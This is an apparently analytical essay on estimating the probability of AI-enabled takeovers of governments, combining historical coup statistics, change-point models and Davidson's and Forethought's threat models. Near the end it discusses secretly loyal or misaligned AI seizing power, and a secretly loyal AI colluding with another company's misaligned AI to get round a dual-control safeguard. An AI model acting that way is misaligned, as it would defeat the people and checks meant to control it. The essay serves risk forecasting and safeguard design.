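Defenders would have AI too. Forethought recommends using advanced cyber capabilities to secure AI companies, government systems and critical infrastructure before automated systems are widely deployed. It also recommends sharing strategic AI with legislators from several parties, auditors and civil society, so that a president's opponents would have equally good advice. If both sides gained equally, many of the effects on the chance of success would cancel out. But a plotter who already commanded the robots would keep an advantage,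 because advice alone would not enable defenders to stop a robot army.

Forethought also expects many potential plotters to be opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. Safeguards that a determined leader could eventually remove would still prevent their attempts. This is a good reason to expect safeguards to reduce m(attempts) more than m(success).

The strongest reason to keep m low in the near term is that partial automation may do little to reduce a leader's dependence on people. Davidson describes a "phase shift" at the point where AI can fully replace people. Until then, a leader still needs the people who work with the AI, and they can refuse. On this view, m should stay near 1 while AI only helps soldiers and officials do their jobs.

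But a coup would not require automating the whole military, so the shift could come early. A few fully automated battalions might be enough if human soldiers expected them to win. The threshold is reached when a force that needs no human cooperation is large enough to make everyone else stand aside.

### Multiplying a baseline or adding to it

A multiplier works badly when the baseline is close to zero. Treisman's estimate for the United States with LIED data was 0.00002% a year. Even a multiplier of 1,000 would raise that only to 0.02%, which is lower than his Polity estimate with no adjustment for AI. This low result does not show that AI poses no danger, because it depends almost entirely on a baseline that the data cannot estimate to so many decimal places.

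Setting a multiplier is hardest for routes to power that did not exist before, because their historical rate is roughly zero and multiplying zero still gives zero. Forethought calls coups using military AI "a wholly new route to seizing power". It also describes a company that automates its own factories and secretly builds an army of small drones. No company executive has ever seized a major state with a robot workforce, and building a private army used to take so many people and so long that governments would have noticed.

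A forecaster can handle such routes by adding a separate hazard, g:

**h = m × h₀ + g**

To estimate g, the forecaster can multiply the number of people in a position to try by the chance that each tries in a given year and the chance that an attempt succeeds. Five executives and officials who each have a 0.5% annual chance of trying and a 20% chance of success would add 0.5% a year. None of these numbers comes from history, but people can at least debate what each will be in the coming years.

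The choice between multiplying and adding can matter more than the choice of m. Davidson's figures imply either a multiplier of about 26 or an added hazard of about 1.7% a year, if the added risk falls within five years. With his own baseline the two are equivalent. With other baselines they give very different five-year probabilities:

| Baseline hazard per year | Multiplied by 26 | With 1.7% a year added |
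|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 3.8% | 8.3% |
| 0.067% (Davidson's) | 8.4% | 8.5% |
| 0.3% | 32.3% | 9.5% |

Applying his multiplier to a baseline of 0.3% would nearly quadruple the risk he had in mind. If he was thinking mainly of new routes, it is safer to use the added hazard than the multiplier, because the added hazard hardly depends on the baseline.

Adding has its own weakness. It gives a fragile democracy and a stable one the same extra risk, although courts, parties and a free press would presumably still make a new kind of takeover harder. Most forecasts will need both terms, with a multiplier for each old route and an added hazard for each new one. For example, using invented adjustments and a total baseline of 0.04%:

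| Route | Baseline per year | Adjustment | Hazard in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup by officers who need human troops | 0.01% | × 0.5 | 0.005% |
| Executive takeover | 0.03% | × 10 | 0.3% |
| Takeover led by an AI company | about 0 | + 0.3% | 0.3% |
| **Total** | **0.04%** | | **0.605%** |

The total gives a 3.0% probability over five years, compared with 0.2% at the baseline. About half of the risk comes from a route with no historical record. Each scenario should appear in only one row. For example, a scenario in which a president orders loyal robots to close the legislature belongs under executive takeover.

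### Eliciting the multiplier

Experts asked for "the AI multiplier" will interpret the question in several different ways. The following procedure makes their answers easier to compare and check.

1. **Fix the conditions.** State the country, the event and the years. Then say how much of the army and government is automated, how far the best AI project is ahead of the others, what guardrails are in place, and who can see how the most dangerous capabilities are being used. Davidson suggests all of these as warning signs. An expert who expects full automation and one who expects almost none should have different multipliers even if they agree about everything else.

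2. **Separate the routes.** Ask about coups, executive takeovers and company-led takeovers one at a time. Use a multiplier where AI would change how often an old kind of takeover happens, and an added hazard where the route would be new.

3. **Ask for two probabilities.** For each old route, ask how likely a takeover is over the period if AI stays at its present level, and how likely it is under the stated conditions. Make sure that the second figure is a total. Then calculate m with the logarithmic formula. An expert who says 0.5% and 6% has a multiplier of 12.3, which is slightly more than the ratio of 12.

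4. **Ask about attempts and success separately.** If the expert expects three times as many coup attempts and thinks that 75% of them would succeed instead of 50%, the multiplier is 3 × 1.5, or 4.5. If this is far from the answer in the previous step, show the expert both figures and ask which one to change.

5. **Remove anything already counted.** The multiplier should leave out whatever a dropped age discount or a clock based on AI progress already covers. Safeguards that close the window should not also lower m for the years after it closes.

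6. **Average the probabilities across the expert's uncertainty.** Suppose the baseline is 0.1% a year and the expert gives an 80% chance that m is 1 and a 20% chance that it is 50. The five-year probability is 0.5% in the first case and 22.1% in the second, so the average is 4.8%. Using the most likely multiplier would give 0.5%, and using the geometric mean of 2.2 would give 1.1%. Both nearly ignore the possibility that accounts for most of the risk.

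7. **Put the result back into plain numbers.** A probability of 4.8% means that about 48 out of 1,000 countries in this position would fall within five years. An expert who finds that absurd should go back to the 20% chance of a fiftyfold increase, because more than nine tenths of those 48 cases come from it.

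## Allowing for a break with the past

A forecaster can multiply the historical rate if the same process continues at a different speed, but needs a new rate if a structural break replaces that process.

For a single country, a multiplier and a break can produce the same hazard. Suppose the American hazard is 0.07% a year, roughly Davidson's baseline, and a forecaster thinks AI could raise it to 3%. The forecaster can model this as a multiplier of 43 or as a break followed by a hazard of 3%. If the forecaster then revises the baseline, the multiplied hazard changes with it, but the hazard after a break stays at 3%. A forecaster who models a break also has to estimate its probability and date, since it may come late or not at all.

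### How change-point and switching models work

A change-point model divides a series of events into periods with different rates and estimates when the rate changed. *Bayesian Computing in the Undergraduate Statistics Curriculum* (2020) introduces the idea using yearly counts of named Atlantic storms from 1851 to 2015. The model assumes exactly one change and estimates the year it happened and the average counts before and after it. In outline, the researcher tries each possible year, works out the two averages, and calculates how probable the observed counts would be.

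The same method works for coups. *African coups in the COVID-19 era* (Chin and Kirkpatrick, 2023) reports between 37 and 44 attempts in Africa in each decade from the 1960s to the 1990s, 23 in the 2000s and 21 in the 2010s. If we take 40 as the count for each of the first four decades, a break in 1990 would mean 40 attempts a decade before it and an average of 28 after it, while a break in 2000 would mean 40 before and 22 after. If attempts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, these counts are about 39 times as likely with a break in 2000 as with one in 1990. Dating the break from the end of the Cold War would therefore have put it about ten years too early.

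A series can also have several breaks. For this case, Chib (1998), in *Estimation and comparison of multiple change-point models*, assigns each observation to a hidden state, which nobody sees directly and which determines the rate. From one period to the next, the process can either stay in its state or move on to the next one. With three states, the yearly transition probabilities might be:

| | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
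|---|---|---|---|
| From state 1 | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| From state 2 | 0% | 95% | 5% |
| From state 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A computer starts with a guess at the rates and works out which years probably belong to which state. It then uses those assignments to re-estimate the rates and transition probabilities, and repeats both steps thousands of times. This gives a probability for each possible break date. The researcher has to choose the number of states in advance, usually by fitting versions with different numbers of states and comparing them.

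Park (2010), in *Structural Change in U.S. Presidents' Use of Force*, used Chib's method to look for changes since the nineteenth century in how American presidents use force abroad. His version is a regression, so each predictor's effect can differ before and after a break. A single multiplier applied to every country's hazard cannot represent that kind of change. For example, wealth might protect democracies before an AI break but not after it.

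In a switching model, the process can also return to an earlier state. The economist James Hamilton used one in 1989 to describe how the American economy moves between growth and recession. Researchers call these models "regime-switching", where "regime" means a hidden state rather than a government. For coups, the two states could be calm and dangerous. If a country has a 5% chance each year of leaving the calm state and a 20% chance of leaving the dangerous one, calm spells last 20 years on average and dangerous spells last five, so the country spends a fifth of its time in the dangerous state. Setting the chance of return to zero turns this into a change-point model.

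These models can estimate a rate for a state only if the researcher has observed enough years in it. They can date a past break approximately, but they don't identify its cause. If the date coincides with a historical event, that is weak evidence that the event caused the break.

### The fall in coups after the Cold War

Africa's record contains a fall and a rise, which makes it a useful test of how quickly anyone could have noticed a break.

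| Period | Attempts in Africa | Attempts per year | Successful coups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each decade, 1960s to 1990s | 37–44 | 3.7–4.4 | 16–26 |
| 2000s | 23 | 2.3 | 8 |
| 2010s | 21 | 2.1 | 10 |
| August 2020 to November 2022 | 11 | 4.7 | 7 |

All these figures come from Chin and Kirkpatrick. The last rate is somewhat inflated because the period begins with a coup and ends with an attempt. Index on Censorship reports that Powell and Thyne counted 13 attempts and eight successes over three full calendar years, 2021 to 2023, or 4.3 attempts a year.

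According to ACCORD, coup attempts in Africa rose just after the Cold War, as governments lost their foreign patrons and faced pressure to democratise. The rate fell only around 2000. When a rate drops from 4 attempts a year to 2.2, it takes about six years of typical counts for the new rate to become 20 times as likely as the old one. An observer relying on counts alone would therefore not have reached that level of confidence until about 2006, some 15 years after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

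The aftermath of coups changed much earlier. Marinov and Goemans (2014), in *Coups and Democracy*, found that the great majority of successful coups before 1991 put durable rulers in power, while most later ones were followed by competitive elections. They attribute the change to international pressure, citing as evidence that the countries most dependent on Western aid were the first to hold elections. Their 2011 working paper, *Electoral Reversals*, which put the dividing line at 1990, reported the pattern about twenty years after the change began.

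A forecaster of lasting AI-enabled control should consider whether AI will change how often takeovers happen and how often they become permanent. AI could make more takeovers permanent without changing how many occur.

Some apparent breaks are gradual trends. Baker and colleagues fitted a smooth trend to the Cline Center's coup data for 1950 to 2021. With no other predictors, their estimates imply that the share of countries with a coup attempt in a given year fell from about 10% to 5.6%. A downward trend remained after they controlled for income, growth, regime age and level of democracy. Adding a separate effect for each decade improved the fit very little, which counts against a sudden worldwide drop at the end of the Cold War.

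The choice of what to count can also create a false break. *Economic development, population and civil war*, which applies a change-point model to civil wars between 1945 and 1999, cites Fearon and Laitin's earlier finding that the number of wars in progress had mostly built up steadily since the 1950s and 1960s because old wars dragged on. Many people had instead believed that the Soviet collapse set off a surge of new wars. Similarly, the number of countries under rulers who had seized power could rise for decades even if the hazard of a seizure stayed the same.

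### The rise in Africa since 2020

Africa had no coup attempts in 2018. The share of African states with an attempt in the previous two years had fallen below 2%, from a peak of nearly 30% in the 1960s. A forecaster who used only the most recent data would have chosen the lowest rate on record just before it rose. By the end of 2022, the share had risen to 13%.

The rise in coups was regional. Chin and Kirkpatrick found that every coup since the start of the pandemic had been in Africa, except the one in Myanmar in February 2021. Axios' *Coups are making a comeback* described the Myanmar coup as the only attempt outside Africa since 2016. A worldwide average would have understated the new risk in the Sahel and overstated it in Latin America.

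Scholars disagreed at first about how to interpret the recent coups. *The Myth of the Coup Contagion*, written after six successful and three failed attempts within twelve months, attributed the cluster to coincidence among countries that were already prone to coups. But it also argued that norms against coups had weakened, so it expected neither the high rates of the Cold War nor a return to the low rates that followed. In March 2023, Chin and Kirkpatrick described a resurgence but called their conclusions tentative. By November 2024, more than four years after the first coup of the wave, Powell (2024) was describing a "new era" in *The Return of Military Regimes*. His main evidence was that none of the African militaries that had taken power since 2021 had handed it to a civilian, even nominally. Earlier juntas had usually done so quickly, and up to half of the countries that had coups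 between 1990 and 2017 counted as democracies within three years.

A simple change-point calculation gives a similar picture of slow recognition. Suppose the calm rate is 2.2 attempts a year, the average for 2000 to 2019, and the dangerous rate is 4, the earlier average. Suppose also that Africa was certainly calm at the end of 2019, and that each year brings a 5% chance of a lasting switch. Each year's calculation has two steps:

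1. Raise the probability of the dangerous state to allow for a switch that year.
2. Multiply the odds of the dangerous state by how much more likely the year's count is at the dangerous rate than at the calm one.

In 2021, for example, six attempts are about six times as likely at the dangerous rate, so a 6.5% probability rises to 29%.

| Year | Attempts | Chance of the dangerous state before the count | After the count |
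|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | 5% | 2% |
| 2021 | 6 | 6% | 29% |
| 2022 | 4 | 33% | 47% |
| 2023 | 3 | 50% | 49% |

After four years, the calculation does not show whether the rate has changed. A conventional test would look more decisive, because at 2.2 attempts a year, 13 or more in three years would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. But that test does not account for how rare breaks are, and people ran it because they had already noticed a cluster.

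The years since 2023 have added evidence for a lasting change. In Guinea-Bissau, soldiers took power on 26 November 2025 and promised elections within a year. A year later they were still in charge and had begun repressing political parties, according to allAfrica's *Guinée Bissau* (2026). In Niger, young soldiers fought forces loyal to the junta in the capital on 29 August 2026. They held an air base for hours until Russian troops helped defeat them, according to ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026). Russia is thought to have only 200 to 300 soldiers in the country, yet they helped save a ruler whose own soldiers had turned on him. A robot guard might protect a ruler in the same way.

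Salah Ben Hammou, who studies coups, argues in *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) that juntas take power promising security, fail to provide it, and so create discontent among the soldiers who bear the losses. If he is right about this feedback loop in Niger, the high risk of coups there partly sustains itself, and a forecaster should expect it to last longer than if a temporary shock had caused it.

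Some striking changes in the data don't last. In 2011, Powell and Thyne pointed out that 12 of the 18 coup attempts since 2003 had succeeded, compared with about half over the whole period. Their totals for 2010 and 2023 suggest that about 18 of the next 34 succeeded, which is roughly half. The earlier cluster was not very surprising, since 18 fair coin tosses give at least 12 heads about 12% of the time.

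### Breaks caused by earlier technologies

The closest historical parallel to a break with the past caused by AI would be an earlier technology that changed who could seize or hold power. Plotters could use radio to persuade a whole army that they had already won, and in Turkey in 2016 the president used a mobile phone to respond to the coup plotters. These examples show that technology affected particular coups, but not whether it changed the overall rate.

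Baker and colleagues list changes in "coordination technology" as one possible reason coup attempts have declined. Their data include an index of how reliable people's information is, which was slightly higher in country-years with an attempt than in those without one. That would fit the idea that good information helps plotters coordinate, but the difference is small and the countries differ in many other ways.

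A better test would compare similar countries that adopted a technology at different times, so that the end of the Cold War or a worldwide rise in incomes could not explain the result. The test would still have limited relevance to full automation, because AI could remove plotters' need for people's cooperation, whereas radio and phones changed how they won it.

### The hazard after an AI break

A change-point model estimates the new hazard rate from events after the break. For an AI break there are no such events, so the estimate depends entirely on the forecaster's judgement.

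Suppose the forecaster's prior is equivalent to having seen a events in b years. After k further events in N years, the Bayesian estimate of the rate is (a + k)/(b + N). Before the break, k and N are both zero for the new state, so the estimate is a/b. Two centuries of American elections do not change that estimate, because they all belong to the old state.

Past breaks are a weak guide to how much AI could change the rate of coup attempts. Africa's rate roughly halved around 2000 and may have roughly doubled after 2020. A forecaster who assumed that AI would cause a break of similar size would rule out a rise from 0.07% to 3%, which would take more than five doublings. But these are only two breaks, and plotters needed soldiers before and after both, so they don't show what would happen if AI removed that need.

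Several years without a takeover are only weak evidence that a country's risk has not risen. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the hazard in the United States has risen to 3% a year, and a 70% chance that it is still 0.07%. After five years without a takeover, the probability of the higher hazard falls only to 27%. A takeover would raise it to about 95%, but too late for the forecast to be useful. Observable conditions, such as how many combat units can operate without human soldiers, are therefore much better evidence of whether AI has caused a break with the past than the absence of coups.

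### Combining the two possibilities

Let p be the probability of a break at the start of the window, h₀ the hazard without a break and h₁ the hazard after one. The probability of a takeover in T years is:

**P = (1 − p)(1 − exp(−h₀T)) + p(1 − exp(−h₁T))**

With a 30% chance of a break, hazards of 0.07% and 3% a year, and a window of five years:

- Without a break, the probability is 1 − exp(−0.0035), or 0.35%.
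- After a break, it is 1 − exp(−0.15), or 13.9%.
- The weighted average is 0.7 × 0.35% + 0.3 × 13.9%, or **4.4%**.

About 4.2 of the 4.4 percentage points come from the possibility of a break.

### The objection that history gives no guide

That breakdown supports a serious objection to the whole method. If AI ends plotters' dependence on other people, the historical rates describe a process that no longer exists. Almost all of the 4.4% comes from the new hazard, which the forecaster has to make up, so on this view calculating the historical rate to two decimal places only makes a guess look scientific.

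I think the objection is right that no amount of coup data can measure the new hazard. The historical rates are still useful, because the forecaster is also unsure whether the break will happen, and they set the risk in the 70% of cases where it doesn't. They matter more to someone who thinks a break is unlikely. With a 1% chance of a break, the five-year probability is 0.49%, and most of that comes from the historical rate.

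Historical rates also give a scale for judging the new hazard. A forecaster who proposes 3% a year can compare it with the estimates for real countries:

| Comparison | Hazard of breakdown per year |
|---|---|
| United States in 2018 (Treisman, Polity) | 0.04% |
| Average electoral democracy, 2000 to 2019 | 1.2% |
| Germany in 1932 (Treisman, Polity) | about 4.6% |
| Chile in 1972 (Treisman) | 11% |

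So 3% means that the United States after an AI break would be more fragile than the average democracy but less fragile than Germany in the year before Hitler took power. People can argue about that comparison more productively than about a bare number. Someone who proposes 30% a year has to explain why the country would be in far more danger than Chile was on the eve of its coup. A single company holding a decisive lead might be a strong enough reason.

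The past offers a rough check on the probability of a break. Two breaks in Africa's coup rate in a little over sixty years would imply a probability of about 3% a year, or 15% over five years. A forecaster who says 30% over five years is therefore claiming that AI makes a break about twice as likely as usual. This check is weak because people picked out the breaks in hindsight, and because most such breaks would be much smaller than the one in the example.

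The recent wave of coups in Africa gives some support for continuing to use old predictors after a break. Chin and Kirkpatrick found that the countries affected were disproportionately poor and had recent histories of coups, as earlier research would predict. The overall rate changed, but the same countries remained most at risk. The dispute is over whether this would still be true after an AI break. Poverty and past coups probably predicted the new wave because its coups relied on discontented soldiers, as earlier ones had. If a takeover required only control of an automated force, the most exposed countries might instead be those with the most advanced AI, which are mostly rich and have few or no recent coups.

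### Breaks that come late or do not last

The 4.4% assumes that the break comes on the first day of the window. If it comes later, the country spends less time in danger. The cumulative hazard is then h₀ for the years before the break plus h₁ for the years after it:

| Break arrives | Probability of a takeover if the break happens | Overall, with a 30% chance of the break |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 13.9% | 4.4% |
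| After 1 year | 11.4% | 3.7% |
| After 2 years | 8.7% | 2.9% |
| After 3 years | 6.0% | 2.1% |
| After 4 years | 3.2% | 1.2% |

If the break is equally likely to happen at any moment in the five years, the average probability of a takeover given a break is 7.3%, and the overall probability is 2.4%. Treating a 30% chance of a break *during* the window as a 30% chance of one at its start would nearly double the estimate.

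The dangerous state may also end. Rivals might catch up with the leading AI project, or a new government might take the army's AI out of one person's control. Suppose the break comes at the start and the dangerous state ends at a rate of 50% a year, so that it would last two years on average. The end of the danger competes with a takeover in the same way as loss of control did, so the probability of a takeover while the danger lasts is:

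0.03/(0.03 + 0.5) × (1 − exp(−0.53 × 5)) = 5.3%

The low hazard in the calmer years that follow adds 0.2 points, for a total of 5.5%. With a 30% chance of the break, the overall probability is 1.9%, less than half the original 4.4%.

The forecaster should include a separate chance that the dangerous state ends only if the window would stay open afterward. If strong safeguards would end both the dangerous state and the window, and the forecaster has already shortened the window to allow for them, including that chance would count the safeguards twice. A switching model is most useful when the danger could return, for example because a later president could cancel the policy that ended it.

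### Counting AI only once

A forecaster who uses both a break and a multiplier can easily count the same effect twice. Suppose the 3% annual hazard after a break already reflects AI replacing soldiers and officials. If the forecaster then multiplies it by ten for the same reason, the hazard becomes 30% a year. The five-year probability after a break rises from 13.9% to 77.7%, and the overall probability rises from 4.4% to 23.6%, without any new reason to expect a takeover.

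The safest approach is to use the multiplier only in the branch without a break, where AI helps people do their jobs but plotters still depend on those people. If that kind of AI multiplies the 0.07% annual baseline by five, the five-year risk in that branch is 1.7%. The branch with a break has its own hazard of 3% a year, which already includes AI's effects and gives a five-year risk of 13.9%. With a 30% chance of a break, the overall probability is 0.7 × 1.7% + 0.3 × 13.9%, or 5.4%.

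The discount for a democracy's age needs the same care. Raising the annual rate from 0.04% to 1.2% because soldiers' loyalty no longer protects the state already assumes a break with the past, so giving the higher rate a 20% weight allows for a 20% chance of one. Adding a further 30% chance of a break for the same reason would count it twice. Similarly, the hazard of a company-led takeover can be included in the 3% or added separately, but not both. Writing down which routes to power the 3% covers, before choosing any other adjustment, prevents most of these mistakes.

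## One opportunity or a continuing risk

Most of the calculations so far use a hazard, so the probability of a takeover grows with the length of the window. This suits a danger that is present every year. But a takeover might instead depend on a single opportunity to take power. For example, a company might automate its research and pull far ahead of its rivals, leaving its chief executive to decide whether to use the lead before anyone catches up. If the opportunity passes unused, a longer window adds no risk.

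Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 8% over five years. As a constant hazard, that is 1.67% a year, and the two approaches agree only at five years:

| Length of the window | Constant hazard | One-shot opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3.3% | 8% |
| 5 years | 8.0% | 8% |
| 10 years | 15.4% | 8% |

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar distinction in his book *Superintelligence*. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains that a state risk comes from being in a situation and grows with the time spent there. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving into a new situation and does not generally depend on how long the move takes.

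### Davidson's chain of steps

The 10% that Davidson gave Filan for the United States in August 2025 is closer to a one-shot estimate, because it has no annual rate behind it. When Filan asked him why he had chosen 10%, he described roughly these steps:

1. A very small number of companies develop superintelligent AI.
2. Control of it stays concentrated, either in the government or in companies whose chief executives face few effective checks.
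3. Those in control start using it to increase their own influence.
4. One of them decides to do something egregious, such as training in a secret loyalty.
5. The plan works.

Davidson's 16% is the combined probability of only the last two steps, at 40% each. For all five steps to have a combined probability of 10%, the first three, which he thought fairly likely, would need a combined probability of about 63%, or roughly 85% each. If they were 70% each, the total would be 5.5%. Davidson named the 10% before he listed any steps, so he used them to explain his guess rather than to calculate it.

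Multiplying the steps is valid only if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Davidson doubted that a leader would go ahead partly because the world might have put checks in place by then, and the same checks would make a plan more likely to fail. Suppose there is an even chance of strong checks, and each of the last two steps has a 10% chance with them and a 70% chance without them. Each step still averages 40%, but the chance of both happening is 25% instead of 16%. Davidson did not say whether his second 40% already assumed that a leader had decided to act. If it did, it needs no such correction.

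The steps could also be linked in a way that lowers the total, because fear of secret misalignment may deter some executives. Filan pointed out that even an executive who was 95% sure of his AI's loyalty would face a 1 in 20 chance of handing power to the AI itself. Davidson conceded that a plotter would probably have to push the AI into the army faster than rival companies did, which would add to the worry. If cautious executives hold back, those who go ahead will tend to underestimate the danger, and their plans will fail more often.

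If the company and head-of-state routes each carry a 10% risk, adding them, as Davidson considered doing, gives 20%, but this counts their shared steps twice. If both routes depend on the same first three steps and are independent after that, the total is 0.625 × (1 − 0.84²), or 18.4%. If the government and the companies are alternative holders of power, the total stays at 10%, because only one of them gets the opportunity. Davidson's description is closer to this second case, because in it the government could take control if it tried, and power would otherwise remain with the companies. But a president and an executive might each control enough AI to try, so the total probably lies between 10% and 18.4%.

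Listing steps can also bias an estimate downwards. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by listing six stages and assigning 50% to each. By the time Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, criticised this reasoning, Trump had passed four of the stages. Prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of the nomination, whereas Silver's figures implied 25%. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy and blames three habits:

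- People fail to update enough on the assumption that the earlier stages went through.
- They overlook other routes to the same outcome.
- They give middling probabilities to every stage, so a long enough list can make anything look unlikely.

The last habit is easy to reproduce with Davidson's final step. He mentioned three technical hurdles: carrying the loyalty into military systems, keeping it hidden, and making sure the AI was not secretly misaligned. If a forecaster cautiously gave each hurdle a 60% chance of being cleared, the plan would have a 22% chance of working, and the combined probability of the last two steps would fall from 16% to 8.6%. To keep the original 40% chance of the plan working, the forecaster would have to give each hurdle about 74%.

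Some people dispute that the method is a fallacy. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate of whether cryonics would work was among those Yudkowsky criticized, replied that his probabilities *were* conditional and that he wanted to see more evidence about how well the method performs. In the same discussion, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time. Davidson's chain has only two steps, both with middling probabilities, so this bias is probably small in his case, and the link between the two steps matters more.

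### Whether the danger passes

In his Future of Life Institute interview, Davidson said he expects society to get past the threat, rather than face it constantly, once AI that maintains a balance of power runs much of the economy, government and army. He first said that this could eliminate the risk, but then qualified the claim because people must still be able to change the AI's rules and could vote for autocracy.

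That qualification means the danger could recur. If people can change the rules, whoever controls the institution that makes the changes gets a new opportunity with each update. New presidents also take office, and new companies build new models. A stable state would need safeguards that survived all these changes.

Even a small residual risk matters over a long period. If the dangerous years carry a 10% risk and the hazard afterwards is 0.1% a year, the total risk after another century is 1 − 0.9 × exp(−0.1), or 18.6%. The residual hazard adds less than half a percentage point over five more years, so forecasters can mostly ignore it over short periods.

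A forecast of a different AI risk fits neither view neatly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. If AI progress is rapid, that probability is 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Those figures imply a hazard of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year after that, so the risk declines but does not end by 2100. The risk of a takeover by people could follow a different course, particularly if the first takeover prevented any others.

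### Opportunities that keep arriving

We can combine the two approaches by treating a continuing risk as a series of opportunities. Suppose opportunities arise at random, on average r times a year, and each leads to a takeover with probability q. Here q is the probability that someone both tries to take over and succeeds.

The number of opportunities in T years then follows a Poisson distribution with mean rT. The chance of getting through n opportunities without a takeover is (1 − q)ⁿ. Averaging this over every possible n gives the chance of getting through the whole period:

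Σ exp(−rT) × (rT)ⁿ/n! × (1 − q)ⁿ = exp(−rT) × exp(rT(1 − q)) = exp(−rqT)

The probability of a takeover is therefore:

**P = 1 − exp(−rqT)**

This is the standard conversion with a hazard of r × q. If an opportunity arises every five years on average and each has an 8% chance of ending in a takeover, the hazard is 1.6% a year. The probability is 7.7% over five years and 14.8% over ten. The five-year figure is slightly below 8% because a five-year window may contain no opportunity, or several.

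A one-shot opportunity arises only once, however long the window lasts. A forecaster choosing between the two approaches therefore has to ask whether a longer window would bring more opportunities.

Some forecasts need both. If p is the probability of a takeover through a single decisive occasion, including the chance that the occasion arises at all, and other opportunities arise independently of it, then:

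**P = 1 − (1 − p) × exp(−rqT)**

If p is 8% and the continuing hazard is 1% a year, the total risk is 12.5% over five years and 16.8% over ten. Doubling the window raises the total risk by about a third.

### When the same plotter and safeguards recur

The formula for repeated opportunities treats their outcomes as independent. But a country may face several attempts with the same laws, auditors and military AI, and if those safeguards stop the first attempt, they will probably stop the next.

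Suppose there is an 80% chance that the safeguards are strong enough to stop every attempt and a 20% chance that they are weak, in which case each opportunity has an even chance of ending in a takeover. The average risk per opportunity is 10%. The table compares this with a series of independent opportunities that also carry a 10% risk each:

| Number of opportunities | Independent | Same safeguards every time |
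|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 15% |
| 5 | 41% | 19.4% |
| 10 | 65% | 20.0% |

The risk in the last column cannot exceed 20%, the chance that the safeguards are weak. Opportunities after the first few add almost nothing to it, so a long series of attempts against the same safeguards is much like a one-shot risk. Surviving an opportunity is also evidence that the safeguards are strong. After one, the chance that they are weak falls from 20% to 11%, and the risk from the next opportunity falls from 10% to 5.6%.

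This reassurance no longer holds if plotters learn from failure. Hugo Chávez went to prison after leading a failed coup in Venezuela in 1992, but he later won the presidency and removed most of the checks on his power. Three opportunities, each with a 5% chance of success, give a total risk of 14%. If the plotter improves and the chances rise from 5% to 10% and then 20%, the total is 32%. Failure can also lower the later risk by exposing the plotter or persuading a government to strengthen its safeguards, but if nobody detects the plot, only the plotter learns from it.

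A patient plotter may pass up poor opportunities. Suppose a president expects three opportunities to seize power during a term, with success chances of 20%, 40% and 60%, but can try only once. Treating these as three separate attempts gives an 81% chance of a takeover, whereas a president who waits for the best opportunity has a 60% chance.

Independence is more plausible between companies. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a secret loyalty at one company would not make one at another particularly likely. He expects accidental misalignment to be more closely correlated, because companies may fail to align their AI for the same reasons. If two companies each have an independent 10% chance of a secret loyalty, and either company's AI could seize the state alone, there is a 19% chance that at least one secretly loyal AI is in a position to do so. If the army uses one company's AI to run its robots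 and the other's to shut them down, a plotter needs secret loyalties in both, and the chance falls to 1%. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that a secretly loyal AI might get around this safeguard by striking a deal with a misaligned AI from the other company, and Davidson agreed.

### Which view the evidence favours

The case for a single decisive opportunity rests mainly on the possibility of a large lead. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that the first company to automate AI research would get such a boost that it could be the only serious competitor for a year, even if its rivals had been close behind. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a small lead could widen because, if growth keeps accelerating, the leader's proportional advantage increases even when everyone is on the same path. A company one year ahead has twice its rival's capacity if capacity doubles every year, and sixteen times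 as much if capacity has doubled every three months over that year. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the possible result as "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligent system can subvert any political or military authority.

There is still little evidence that this will happen. The leading companies were only a few months apart in June 2026, and nobody has observed how a lead changes once AI does nearly all the research. A year-long lead would also give an executive many chances to act. But the same executive would face largely the same safeguards each time, so the risk would still be closer to that of a single opportunity than to that of a series of independent ones.

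The evidence suggests that executive takeovers are a continuing risk. Leaders in Venezuela and Hungary removed checks on their power over years, and their opponents had repeated chances to stop them. Forethought considers coups a significant risk, especially if one project is far ahead of its competitors or if an army deploys fully autonomous systems. A project's lead may last only months, but an army may keep these systems for decades, and every new commander-in-chief would inherit them.

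New models could also create new opportunities. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* argues that Anthropic's Mythos model reduced the number of people needed to cause targeted disruption. If later models reduce that number further, people who could not have attempted a takeover with one generation of AI may be able to with the next.

A forecast for the United States should therefore probably treat a company-led takeover mostly as a one-time risk and an executive takeover mostly as a continuing one. Only the continuing part of the risk grows with the length of the window, and applying Davidson's single 10% figure to both hides this.

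### Slowing AI, shortening the window and strengthening safeguards

Slowing AI before the window opens gives a country more time to prepare without adding years of exposure, while slowing it afterwards adds both preparation time and exposure. With a continuing hazard of 1.67% a year and a one-shot risk of 8%, an extra year in the window reduces the total risk only if the added preparation cuts the one-shot risk to below about 6.5%. The extra year could add less risk if the hazard depends on AI progress rather than calendar time.

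Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute survey said that rapid progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt, which is a reason to expect some benefit from slowing down. They were discussing global catastrophes, but new laws and military audits take time too. Bostrom reached a similar conclusion about AI in general. According to *Superintelligence 27*, he mostly disfavours faster progress in computer hardware because he judges the risk of waiting to be low compared with the step risk from AI.

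Shortening the window reduces a continuing risk almost in proportion, but it does not reduce the risk from a single opportunity that arises however short the window is. It could even increase that risk if a government ended the window early by rushing AI into the army with poorly tested safeguards.

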